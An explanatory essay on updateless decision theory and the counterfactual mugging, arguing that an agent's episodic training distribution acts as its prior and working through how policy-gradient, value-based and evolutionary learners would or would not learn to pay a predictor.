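# Episode boundaries as the prior in updateless behaviour of trained agents

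## Policies, priors and the counterfactual mugging

An updateless agent picks its response to an observation by how well that response does across all the situations it might have met, including those the observation rules out, weighted by how likely they were beforehand. Decision theorists developed the idea around 2009 for puzzles in which someone predicts what the agent will do. It also bears on reinforcement learning, which adjusts all of an agent's responses together to raise its average reward over many runs. The resulting agent may therefore be updateless with respect to the mix of runs it trained on.

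### An agent trained by trial and error

Suppose a robot in a simulated building stands at a junction between a left and a right corridor, one of which has a charger at the end. A lamp at the junction glows green or amber. The robot chooses a corridor, and if it chooses wrongly, it walks back and takes the other one. It loses 1 point for each corridor length it walks and gains 10 for reaching the charger, so it scores 9 points if its first choice is right and 7 if it is wrong. The simulator then puts the robot back at the junction, places the charger afresh and starts again.

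One such run is an *episode*, after which the environment resets. The total reward from an episode, here 9 or 7, is its *return*, and it counts towards all the choices the agent made in that episode. The *observation* is whatever the robot receives as input when it acts. Here that is only the lamp's colour, but in a more elaborate agent it would include any memory the agent carries. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation, such as "on green, go left 95% of the time; on amber, 20%". The learning algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy, tries out actions, and shifts these probabilities towards the actions that have brought high returns.

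The *training distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the simulator draws its episodes. Suppose the charger is on the left in 60% of episodes, and the lamp glows green in 75% of the episodes with the charger on the left and amber in 75% of those with it on the right. A robot that follows the lamp (left on green, right on amber) chooses the correct side 75% of the time and averages 8.5 points, while a robot that always goes left averages 8.2. If the simulator instead puts the charger on the left in 90% of episodes, with the building and rewards unchanged, following the lamp still averages 8.5 but always going left averages 8.8, so the best policy ignores the lamp.

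A robot that reasoned about each episode separately would choose the same actions. On seeing amber, it would work out that the charger is still on the left with probability 0.75, and go left. In this building, choosing the whole policy in advance leads to the same behaviour as choosing each action after looking at the lamp.

### The counterfactual mugging

It does make a difference in a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Omega, a perfectly honest being that reliably predicts what others will do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the toss, when Omega reports that the coin came up tails and asks for the money.

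| Response on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The case for refusing is that the coin has already landed, so paying loses the agent $100 and gains it nothing. Nesov ruled out the usual ways around this. The agent did not know about the game, so it could not have signed a binding contract. In a postscript, he added that the deal is unique and that the coin is deterministic, so a reader who believes in many quantum worlds cannot appeal to a richer copy of the agent for whom the coin fell the other way. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an agent should pay if the problem keeps recurring, because paying improves its chances of getting the $10,000 next time. That forward-looking reason does not apply when the problem occurs only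 once.

The argument for paying is that someone who could decide before the toss what sort of agent to be would choose to be one that pays, for an average gain of $4,950. Omega's prediction depends on what sort of agent you are. A commenter under the post described the opposite case, in which the coin lands heads and Omega explains that you would have received $10,000 if you weren't the sort of person who refuses.

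Omega need not be infallible for this to work. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes this point about prediction problems in general. In the mugging, suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whether the agent is disposed to pay or to refuse. Paying then has the higher expected value before the toss if 5,000(2q − 1) > 50, so Omega only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time.

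Someone who refuses to pay can object that the average assumes what is in dispute, because it counts money from a heads case that the agent knows did not happen. One answer is a symmetrical version of the game, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that would pay on either side ends with $9,900 for certain. An agent that considers only the side it sees refuses either way and ends with nothing, so the payer's advantage does not rest on an average. The objector can reply that the best result, $10,000, goes to an agent that refuses on the side it sees and would have paid on the other. But no agent can arrange that without knowing in advance how the coin will fall.

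### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

Puzzles with predictors predate the counterfactual mugging. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers it in full. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left the box empty.

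Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that it performs that act. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 on average and two are worth $11,000. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its act would cause. Its choice cannot affect whether the million is there, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both.

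Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, because once an agent has seen tails, paying neither causes a $10,000 payment nor is evidence for one. Yet LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that both would have promised to pay if asked early enough. Philosophers and economists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent would commit beforehand to something that it will not do when the time comes. If Omega scans the agent and simulates it, the two differ in how late they will commit. The evidential agent will commit at any time before it learns the result of the toss, but the causal agent will commit only before the scan, because a later promise cannot change the copy that Omega already has. All this assumes that the agent is sure it is not itself the copy. An agent that is unsure may pay for ordinary reasons, since a payment inside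 the simulation earns the $10,000 outside it.

Causal decision theorists can reply to the charge of inconsistency by distinguishing a disposition from an act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this reply for Newcomb's problem, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the moment arrives. The same distinction applies to the mugging. When the agent is a person, there is still disagreement over whether to judge the disposition or the act. This disagreement is less pressing for a trained agent, because training produces the dispositions and an observer can investigate which ones it produces.

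### Updateless decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the theory that later took the name updateless decision theory. Its contrast with ordinary choice is easiest to see in symbols. Let w range over the ways the world might be, let P(w) be the agent's prior probability for each, that is, its probability before any observation, and let U be the value of the outcome. An *updateful* agent that observes o picks the action a that maximises

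Σ P(w | o) · U(a, w),

so worlds that o rules out drop from the sum. An *updateless* agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · U(π, w),

and then does whatever π prescribes for o. The winner is the *ex ante optimal policy*, the best one as judged before any observation. In the formal restatement by McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent performs this calculation once, before any input arrives, and from then on only looks up the answer.

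Dai's first version used the prior but chose a response to each observation separately, which can leave the agent with less money. In an example from LessWrong, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have answered differently on seeing the other side. If the agent chooses one response at a time and expects that it would say $10 on the other side, its best answer on this side is also $10. An agent that chooses both responses together says $20 for each. Dai's revised version therefore selects whole policies.

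Dai modelled the counterfactual mugging as a short program. One part runs the agent's decision procedure when Omega asks for the money, and another runs Omega's prediction of that procedure. The output "give $100" affects both parts, so the agent counts a loss of $100 and a gain of $10,000, each at half weight, and pays.

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches balls being drawn from an urn that held five red and five white, and states the probability of red before each draw. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders gives 1/2 for the first ball and, after a red one, 4/9 for the second, the same figures as ordinary updating. When the payoff after each observation depends only on the response to that observation, the prior sum splits into one part per observation, and maximising each part is the same as updating on that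 observation and then choosing the best response. This is the case for the robot at the junction. The sum doesn't split this way when the payoff in one case depends on what the policy would do in another. In the counterfactual mugging, for example, the payoff on heads depends on the response to tails.

Reward of this second kind is *policy-dependent*. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study learning agents that face such reward in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, and they think it is common wherever AI systems deal with others who know something about them. In their example, other drivers know that a certain make of self-driving car rarely takes risks, so they cut in front of it more often. The result of driving carefully on a given day therefore depends on how the car drives in general.

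### Why an updateless agent needs a prior

An updateless agent keeps acting on its original prior however much evidence it sees, so it can't correct a poor prior as an updateful agent often can. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, questions where the 0.5 in Nesov's expected-value calculation comes from. The agent already knows that the coin fell tails when it chooses, whereas 0.5 is the probability for someone who knows about the toss but not its result. If the prior probability of heads is h, the expected value of paying is 10,000h − 100(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. An updateless agent whose prior for heads is lower than that will refuse to pay.

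The prior also has to cover which games the agent might face. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Refusing is worth $10,000p on average and paying is worth $4,950(1 − p), so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. This holds even after the agent meets Omega, because an updateless agent still weights the No-mega cases by their prior probability.

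A broad prior can include stranger figures than No-mega. Abram Demski, in *In defense of open minded UDT* (2024), worries that an updateless agent with such a prior would probably fail to learn, because odd hypotheses would lead it to obey the commands of imaginary gods. A commenter asked in reply why a reasonable prior would not solve this problem, as it must for any Bayesian agent. The comparison is partly fair, but a Bayesian agent can drop a hypothesis once its observations rule it out, while an updateless agent continues to weigh the cases in which that hypothesis was true.

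In Dai's design, the programmer writes the prior into the agent's code as a set of possible worlds and their weights. Some versions of the mugging replace the coin with an uncertain mathematical fact, which also needs a weight. The designers of the robot at the junction supply only a simulator, a reward and a learning rule. Training then produces a table of responses or a neural network, which need not contain a list of worlds or their probabilities. If an agent trained this way hands over the $100 when Omega asks, it behaves as though heads still had a weight of more than 1 in 101. The designers didn't specify that weight, so its origin needs explaining.

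## The argument that the training distribution serves as the prior

The weight on heads can come from the simulator. A designer who trains an agent on thousands of muggings must choose how often the coin lands heads, and the average return of every policy depends on that frequency. An agent with the highest possible average return therefore behaves as though the frequency were its prior, even if it doesn't store that number anywhere.

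### Two sums of the same form

An updateless agent picks the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) · U(π, w).

Now take an agent in episodic training. Let e stand for whatever the simulator draws at the start of an episode, such as the position of the charger or the side on which a coin lands, and let D(e) be the training probability of that draw. Let R(π, e) be the average return of policy π in episodes that start from e. Over many episodes, the average return of π approaches

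Σ D(e) · R(π, e).

This sum has the same form as the first, with draws in place of worlds, training probabilities in place of the prior, and return in place of utility. Neither sum has a term for what the agent has observed, so observations matter only as inputs the policy can depend on.

The numbers come from different places, though. In McAllister's version of the theory, an updateless agent has to use a "mathematical intuition" to work out in advance what would happen under each policy, including what a predictor would do. A trained agent needs no theory of predictors, because the simulator runs the policy, the simulated predictor responds to it, and the return reflects the result. An updateless agent may also give weight to worlds that never exist, whereas the heads episodes in training do take place.

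A training distribution also acts as a prior in a more ordinary sense. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) studied agents with memory that train on a family of tasks. Some were prediction tasks and others were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payouts. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, which take the mix of tasks in the family as their prior and update on each result. Bayes-optimal agents were also fixed points of training, so further training would not move an agent away from that behaviour.

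These agents update on what they see, but an updateless agent also does this when updating is the best policy, as with the balls in the urn. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that selects whole policies can always act as if it conditioned on its observations, whereas conditioning does not always lead to the actions the best policy would take. The best policy updates in a bandit task, but in a counterfactual mugging with a fair coin it pays, even though the agent can be certain by then that the coin fell tails.

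### The four premises

The argument that a trained agent pays in the mugging has four premises:

1. Training scores each policy by its average return over episodes from the training distribution.
2. Learning finds the policy with the highest score, and the score includes gains and losses that reach the agent through a predictor.
3. The coin lands heads in some training episodes and tails in others.
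4. The agent responds in use as it learned to respond in training.

Under the first two premises, the trained policy is the one that is optimal ex ante, with the training distribution as the prior. Under the third, both outcomes have some weight in that prior. If heads was common enough in training and the fourth premise also holds, an agent that meets Omega after training hands over the $100.

The first premise only describes how designers set up this kind of training. Later sections test the other three, because a learning algorithm may not find the best policy, the coin may have landed the same way in every episode, and the response may not generalize beyond training.

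The second premise also requires a predictor that responds to the policy under evaluation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, formally model such cases using environments that contain "dependants". These may be predictors or similar agents, and each one's behaviour is some function of the agent's policy. As with Omega's scan, timing matters to a causal agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent at any later time would still plan to take both boxes.

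Suppose that in a simulator, Omega predicts by consulting a copy of the network saved before training. The payout on heads then doesn't depend on what the current policy would do, so paying on tails only loses money, and the highest-scoring policy refuses to pay. Paying can score higher only if Omega consults the current policy.

### The mugging as a training problem

Let q be the share of training episodes in which the coin lands heads, and let p be the probability that the policy pays when Omega asks. On heads, Omega samples the policy's response to the request once and pays $10,000 if that response is to pay. The average return is

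p · (10,000q − 100(1 − q)).

The expression is linear in p, so the best policy always pays when the bracket is positive and never pays when it is negative. The bracket is positive when q exceeds 1/101, the same threshold that applied to an updateless agent's prior for heads. When q is exactly 1/101, every value of p does equally well.

| Share of heads in training | Average return if the policy always pays | Best response |
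|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$4,950 | Pay |
| 10% | +$910 | Pay |
| 2% | +$102 | Pay |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuse |

A policy that always refuses averages zero in every row.

A faithful simulation of a fair coin belongs in the top row. But designers may filter out heads episodes because the agent makes no decision in them. If they keep every tails episode and a fraction k of the heads episodes, then q = k/(1 + k), and paying is no longer optimal once k falls below 1 in 100. Keeping one heads episode in 199 lowers q to 0.5%, where paying loses $49.50 per episode. The simulated coin is still fair, so the prior must be the distribution as training weights it, not the coin's true chance.

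The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose a real coin lands heads only 0.5% of the time, but the designers balance the training data with equal numbers of heads and tails. The agent learns to pay, and then loses an average of $49.50 per game with the real coin.

A change to the rewards can have the same effect as a change to the weights. If the designers cap every reward at 100 in either direction, perhaps to keep large payouts from destabilising learning, a payer gains only 100 on heads and still loses 100 on tails, so paying is optimal only when q is above one half. Similarly, doubling the payout on heads has the same effect as counting every heads episode twice. Somebody who sees only the agent's choices can't tell a change in the rewards from a change in the weights, and has to know the reward before inferring anything about the prior.

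The threshold for q also depends on the predictor's accuracy. Cooper and colleagues discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right 75% of the time, and show that it can simulate the agent in half of all cases and guess at random in the rest. If Omega predicts in this way, a policy that pays receives the $10,000 in 75% of heads episodes, and one that refuses receives it in 25%. Paying then gains only 5,000q on average from heads episodes, and the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%.

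The same reasoning applies when no coin is involved. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. Suppose she loses 10 points from a theft and another 30 from retaliating, and that Bob steals in 50% of episodes if her policy is to forgive but in 5% if it is to retaliate. The forgiving policy averages −5 points per episode and the retaliating one −2, so training favours retaliation even though it lowers her score in every episode with a theft. Here the policy also changes how often the agent encounters a theft.

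The trained agent pays because training selected its policy for its average return over all episodes. Someone who favours refusing might object that this differs from Nesov's problem, where the deal is unique. The agent in training meets Omega thousands of times, and a refuser can accept that paying makes sense in a recurring game. The objection is right about the learning process, which takes into account both the winnings from heads and the losses from tails. But the forward-looking reason for paying in a recurring game does not apply here, because the return of a tails episode includes nothing from later heads episodes, and this Omega consults the policy, not a record of past payments. An agent that sought only the highest return for its current episode, and knew it was in a real tails episode, would therefore refuse.

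### Christiano's comment on forgetful agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, connected this kind of training with updateless choice in 2015. *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, by the pseudonymous forum user IAFF-User-111 (2015), had proposed a model that gives the probability of each course of events under each policy. Christiano first objected that causal, evidential and updateless agents would all behave alike in such a setting. If a policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, an action is evidence only of its own effects. What the agent does after an observation then affects only what follows that observation, so updating on it makes no difference.

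He suggested that forgetting might be an exception. An agent that keeps no record of where it has been may have to give the same response in several places, and its policy affects which of those places it is likely to be in. As far as he could tell, the only algorithm in use for such agents was direct policy search, which adjusts the policy directly to raise its return. He wrote, "If episodes are independent, this is the same as UDT (not CDT)," referring to updateless and causal decision theory.

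For example, suppose the robot's route has two identical junctions, and it cannot remember whether it has already passed one. It scores 0 if it turns off at the first, 4 if it turns off at the second, and 1 if it goes straight past both. A policy that goes straight with probability s at each junction has an average score of 4s(1 − s) + s², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at s = 2/3. Direct policy search can find this policy by trying different values of s, without the robot estimating which junction it is at.

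A causal agent has to assign a probability to being at each junction. If it expects to go straight with probability 2/3 at the other junction, going straight now is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, while turning is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second. The two actions have equal value only if the agent assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first junction. At any other probability, one action looks better and the agent departs from the best policy.

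The figure of 0.6 comes from the best policy, under which the robot reaches the first junction in every episode and the second in two thirds of them, so 60% of its visits are to the first. Cooper and colleagues use the term "generalised thirding" for assigning probabilities this way, in proportion to how often the agent would be in each position. They cite a proof by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that a causal agent with these beliefs can always endorse the ex ante optimal policy when all the dependence comes from exact copies of the agent.

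The mugging has the same structure if Omega predicts by running a simulation that the agent cannot tell from reality. If Omega runs it only on heads, a share q of all requests for $100 come from inside a simulation, where paying earns the real agent $10,000, and the rest come from the real Omega. A causal agent that treats these shares as its probabilities of being in each position values paying at 10,000q − 100(1 − q), so it pays at the same threshold as the updateless agent.

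Whether Christiano's "(not CDT)" holds therefore depends on what the causal agent believes about its own position. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors that do not literally simulate anyone, as long as the prediction varies smoothly with the policy. They also show that for some predictors whose response jumps abruptly, no reasonable theory of the agent's beliefs about its position always works. In many of those cases, the highest average still identifies a best policy. Where both accounts apply, seeing an agent pay is not enough to tell which kind of reasoning it uses, or whether it reasons at all.

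At the end of the 2015 discussion, IAFF-User-111 replied that the proposed model could include correlations between the policy and the world that do not run through the agent's actions. Christiano agreed and conceded that the model would then distinguish between the theories, but he added that if the model reflects an agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour, one cannot in general find the expected return by summing over possible courses of events. He compared this to training one model to predict the average of a quantity and another to predict the probability of each value, where the two models need not agree. A measured average return avoids this difficulty because it comes from episodes that have already run. Christiano's remark about policy search was about forgetful agents in particular, and he offered no proof of it.

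### Whether planning in advance is enough

Michael Cohen proposed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator who enters its rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent seeks reward only within the current episode. When one reader asked whether the agent might trade rewards with itself across episodes, Cohen answered that it was a causal decision theorist. In 2019 Wei Dai followed up by asking whether it wasn't really "updateless within an episode", since it finds the best policy at the start and follows it to the end.

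Cohen thought "updateless" was a reasonable word for his agent, but said the agent was not updateless in Dai's sense. An updateless decision theorist allows that its choice of policy could affect the world other than through its actions, because another agent might simulate it perfectly and a different policy would change what the simulation shows. Cohen's agent assumes that its policy affects the world only through its actions. Under this assumption, it gets the same result whether it calculates everything at the start or works out each action as it goes. A plan made at the start includes an instruction for every position the agent might reach, and the agent calculates each instruction just as it would on arriving there. Cohen identified this calculation as causal decision theory. He added, less confidently, that under this assumption a causal agent would have no reason to change how it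 makes decisions. Later in the same discussion, he described the agent as both updateless and causal.

The two methods agree, as they did for the robot at its single junction, because what the agent does at a position cannot change the probability of reaching it. This holds only if the agent can tell the positions apart, which the forgetful robot cannot do, and if nothing elsewhere depends on what the agent would do at that position.

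In the counterfactual mugging, the payout on heads depends on whether the agent's policy is to pay on tails. Suppose an agent built on Cohen's assumption chooses its policy before Omega tosses a fair coin. It treats the chance of a payout on heads as fixed, so paying on tails appears to cost $50 on average and bring in nothing, and the agent decides to refuse. Scoring policies by measured return instead favours paying, because returns from heads episodes are higher when the policy pays on tails. Choosing a policy before the toss is therefore not enough to make an agent updateless in any sense that changes its behaviour. The comparison between policies must also include effects that bypass the agent's actions.

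Textbook reinforcement learning usually leaves out such effects. Its standard models have the environment respond to the current state and action, not to the policy itself, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

Their own agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which an agent judges a policy by its worst case wherever it has no grounds for assigning probabilities. The framework also lets the agent choose after an observation while still evaluating policies as it would have beforehand. When an observation rules out a branch of events, the agent adds the expected return from that branch to a running offset, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would discard that return.

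If an agent in the mugging calculated this offset separately for each policy, then after seeing tails it would still value paying at 4,950, the sum of 5,000 from heads and −50 from tails. A policy trained on average return needs no offset, because its score already includes the returns from heads episodes.

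## Learning algorithms that do not find the best policy over episodes

With a fair coin, a policy that pays in the counterfactual mugging has a higher average return than one that refuses, but a learning algorithm may not find it. Many common algorithms make each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it, and never compare the returns of whole policies. In the mugging, the $10,000 never follows a payment, so an agent trained this way can learn to refuse even if Omega tosses a fair coin in every episode.

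### Two terms in the gradient

Many learning algorithms work by estimating a gradient, which is the rate at which average return changes as the policy changes, and then moving the policy in the direction that raises the return. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and let π_θ(a | o) be the probability of action a after observation o. To keep the formula short, suppose the agent acts at most once per episode. Let r(e, a, θ) be the average return when the episode starts from draw e and the agent takes action a. It depends on θ as well because a predictor may respond to the policy. The average return is then

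J(θ) = Σ D(e) Σ π_θ(a | o) · r(e, a, θ),

where the first sum runs over draws and the second over actions. Since θ appears in two places, the product rule gives two terms:

∇J = Σ D(e) Σ ∇π_θ(a | o) · r(e, a, θ) + Σ D(e) Σ π_θ(a | o) · ∇r(e, a, θ).

The first, the *action term*, measures what happens if the agent acts differently while every predictor behaves as before. The second, the *prediction term*, measures what happens if the predictors respond to the new policy while the agent's actions stay the same.

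Standard algorithms estimate only the action term. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is normally enough because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters and so drop out of the derivative, even though the environment strongly affects which courses of events the agent samples.

The proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also splits a gradient into a "policy term" and a "value term", but its value term covers the agent's own later actions. Repeating the split at each later step turns the value term into a series of action terms. The same expansion doesn't work for the prediction term, because the agent takes no later action that corresponds to it.

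In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) proved a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that shift in response to the policy, and built a learning algorithm on it. They were interested in algorithms that change their surroundings after deployment. The calculation below, which applies their work to the mugging, is new and does not come from their paper.

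### The mugging with a fair coin

If p is again the probability that the agent pays when Omega asks, the average return with a fair coin is 4,950p, so the full gradient with respect to p is +4,950.

| Part of the gradient | From tails episodes | From heads episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action term | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Prediction term | 0 | +5,000 | +5,000 |
| Sum | −50 | +5,000 | +4,950 |

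A sampled-action policy gradient recovers only the first row. After each episode, it multiplies the return by the slope of the log-probability of each recorded action. If the agent pays in tails episodes with probability p, this slope is 1/p for a payment. Each payment returns −100, so tails episodes contribute p · (−100) · (1/p) = −100 on average. Refusals return zero and contribute nothing. In heads episodes, the agent never faces Omega's request, so there is no action to credit with the $10,000. Averaged over heads and tails, the update is −50.

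Suppose training starts with an agent that pays 90% of the time and averages $4,455 per episode. Each update makes payment a little less likely on average, so the average return falls towards zero. Longer training doesn't help, because the error is a bias and not noise. Many implementations subtract a typical return from each episode's return to make the updates less noisy, but this leaves the average update at −50.

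A larger share of heads doesn't help either. With a share q of heads, the action term is −100(1 − q), which is negative for every q below 1. If 99% of episodes land heads, the full gradient is +9,899 but the sampled-action gradient is −1, so the agent behaves as though heads had no weight.

The designers might give the agent a choice of actions on heads, such as thanking Omega or staying silent, that doesn't affect the payout. The $10,000 then reinforces whichever action the agent happened to take. These reinforcements cancel on average, and paying on tails still gets no credit.

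### Recording the predictor's run of the policy

The update includes the missing 5,000 if Omega predicts by running the policy and the training software records that run as an action. On heads, Omega gives the policy the same request that the agent would receive on tails. If the policy answers "pay", which it does with probability p, the episode returns $10,000. Crediting this return to the recorded answer contributes p · 10,000 · (1/p) = 10,000 in the average heads episode, or 5,000 after weighting by the coin. Adding the −50 from tails makes the update +4,950, so the agent learns to pay.

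The software now treats one more run of the network as part of the agent's behaviour in the episode, while Omega, the coin and the rewards stay the same. An episode therefore has one boundary in time, where the simulator resets, and another that separates the runs of the policy that count as actions from those that don't. A programmer who writes Omega as a function inside the simulator might set this second boundary without noticing, by leaving that function's calls to the policy out of the training log.

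The boundary also affects the agent's apparent prior. Suppose the software records Omega's run in only a share c of heads episodes. The average update is then 5,000c − 50, so the agent learns to pay only if c is above 1%. The same threshold applies if designers keep only a share k of heads episodes, because for this kind of learner, failing to record Omega's run has the same effect as deleting the episode.

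Recording too much can cause the opposite error. When Omega consults a copy of the network saved before training, the best policy is to refuse. But if that copy always pays and the software records its answers as the current policy's, training will still teach the agent to pay. The recorded runs have to come from the policy being trained.

Some predictors do not produce a run of the agent that can be recorded. For example, Omega might read the probability p directly from the network and pay $10,000 times p. If the designers know this formula, they can differentiate it and add the prediction term to the gradient themselves. Otherwise they need a method that does not assign credit to individual actions.

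### Value-based learners and ratifiable policies

Another large family of algorithms learns values instead of adjusting probabilities directly. A value-based learner estimates the return that follows each action in each situation, and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied such learners in what they call Newcomblike decision processes, where rewards depend on the agent's policy and later states may too.

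Bell and colleagues' main result uses an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected return of any available action, given that the agent is following that policy. They proved that any policy a value-based learner settles on must be strongly ratifiable in every situation the learner meets infinitely often. The proof assumes that the value estimates become accurate for whatever policy the learner settles on, and that the learner eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. If some other action were better, its estimate would eventually be higher, and the learner would move away from the policy.

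In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of taking that box alone. Under any fixed policy, taking only the opaque box earns 10p on average and taking both boxes earns 10p + 5. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to take both boxes every time, which earns 5. A value-based learner can't settle on the best policy, which is to take only the opaque box every time and earns 10.

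Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient learners for future work, but the two-term gradient suggests a similar outcome. The average return in this game is 5 + 5p, and its gradient is the sum of an action term of −5 and a prediction term of +10. A sampled-action learner follows the action term and ends up taking both boxes.

The theorem also applies to the mugging. Once the coin has landed tails, paying returns −100 and refusing returns 0 under every policy, so only refusing is strongly ratifiable. But learners that stop exploring need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions the policy takes have equal value, and any policy that always takes the same action satisfies it. A learner that starts with an estimate of −500 for refusing, and never tries it, could therefore go on paying forever. It would pay just as readily if Omega gave nothing on heads, so its paying has little to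 do with being updateless.

Value-based learning does find the best policy in some problems with predictors. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which escaping is worth 10, meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 and meeting him in Damascus is worth 0. The best policy goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and it is also the only ratifiable policy. The learner chose at random at first, then increasingly favoured the city with the higher estimated value. It reliably reached the best policy if it reduced the randomness slowly enough.

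In other problems, the learners reached no stable result. In one, they played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose moves with the same probabilities as the learner, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10. The learners kept shifting between moves in the simulated runs, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners never settle. They also proved that a broad class of learners almost surely fails to converge in a three-action problem they constructed, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

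*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws a similar distinction for environments that change in response to a policy. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it produces, and *performatively optimal* if it has the highest return once the environment has responded. A performatively optimal policy need not be stable, and it can earn more than a stable one. Paying in the mugging is performatively optimal but not stable, because an agent that refused on tails would gain another $50 per episode if it still received the payouts on heads.

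### Scoring whole policies

Evolutionary search avoids the problem of credit because it does not record which action earned a reward. It generates several variants of a policy, runs each through many episodes, keeps those with the highest average returns and repeats. In the mugging, a variant that pays 60% of the time averages $2,970 and one that pays 40% of the time averages $1,980, so the search favours the first.

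Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values to policies in this way. Those learners generally converge to the policy with the highest expected return among the ones they consider.

Comparing the two variants takes more data than an update based on single actions would suggest, because returns in the mugging vary widely. The variants' true averages differ by $990. If each plays 100 episodes, the measured difference has a standard error of about $610, so the worse variant will sometimes have the higher average. With 400 episodes each, the standard error falls to about $305.

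A learner can also estimate the full gradient from small differences in the returns of whole policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such an estimate to reach performatively optimal policies, under certain conditions on the problem. Bell and colleagues raise another possibility, training a second model to predict a policy's return from the policy itself. In principle this avoids the failures they found, though they say it remains to be seen how practical it is.

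Whole-policy methods select paying only if Omega's prediction depends on the particular variant being scored. Suppose a hundred variants train side by side, and on heads Omega consults one chosen at random from all of them. Payers and refusers then receive the same average payout on heads, but payers lose an additional $50 per episode on tails. The search will therefore select refusers, and as they spread, the payouts on heads disappear for everyone.

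### Whether an agent could learn what Omega does

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, raised a more general objection in a comment under Lukas Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Decision theorists usually give the agent a correct description of its problem and ask what it should do. Kosoy argued that what the agent should do can't be separated from how it could have learned that description.

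She thought that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a repeated Newcomb's problem, because taking one box earns more money. The theorem about ratifiable policies doesn't contradict this, though it appears to, because the predictor in its Newcomb example knows only the policy's probabilities and not the action that the agent will draw from them. If the predictor foresees the action itself, taking one box regularly yields the larger sum, and Bell and colleagues agree that this is an ordinary learning problem. In the mugging, such foresight doesn't help a learner that relies on recorded actions, because on heads the agent makes no choice for Omega to foresee.

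Kosoy's objection concerned this case. A typical learning agent's hypotheses describe how the environment responds to what has happened so far. They don't describe an Omega that responds to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy thought it "unclear how can any agent learn such a fact from empirical observations".

For example, an agent that always pays will receive $10,000 every time the coin lands heads. It would have exactly the same record if Omega gave $10,000 to everyone on heads, and in that case it would do better to refuse to pay. The agent could refuse for a while to see whether the payouts stop. If they did, it might conclude that Omega remembers past refusals, since in a heads episode the agent records only the payout, not how it would have answered on tails.

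Her remedy was to let the agent precommit. If the agent can bind itself to pay before the toss, the commitment is an observable action that precedes both outcomes, and the agent can learn what follows from it. This would also fix the sampled-action gradient. If an agent refuses to pay unless it has committed, committing returns $4,950 on average and not committing returns zero, so the learner credits the commitment correctly. But the agent must have a chance to commit before the toss, which Nesov's original problem does not allow.

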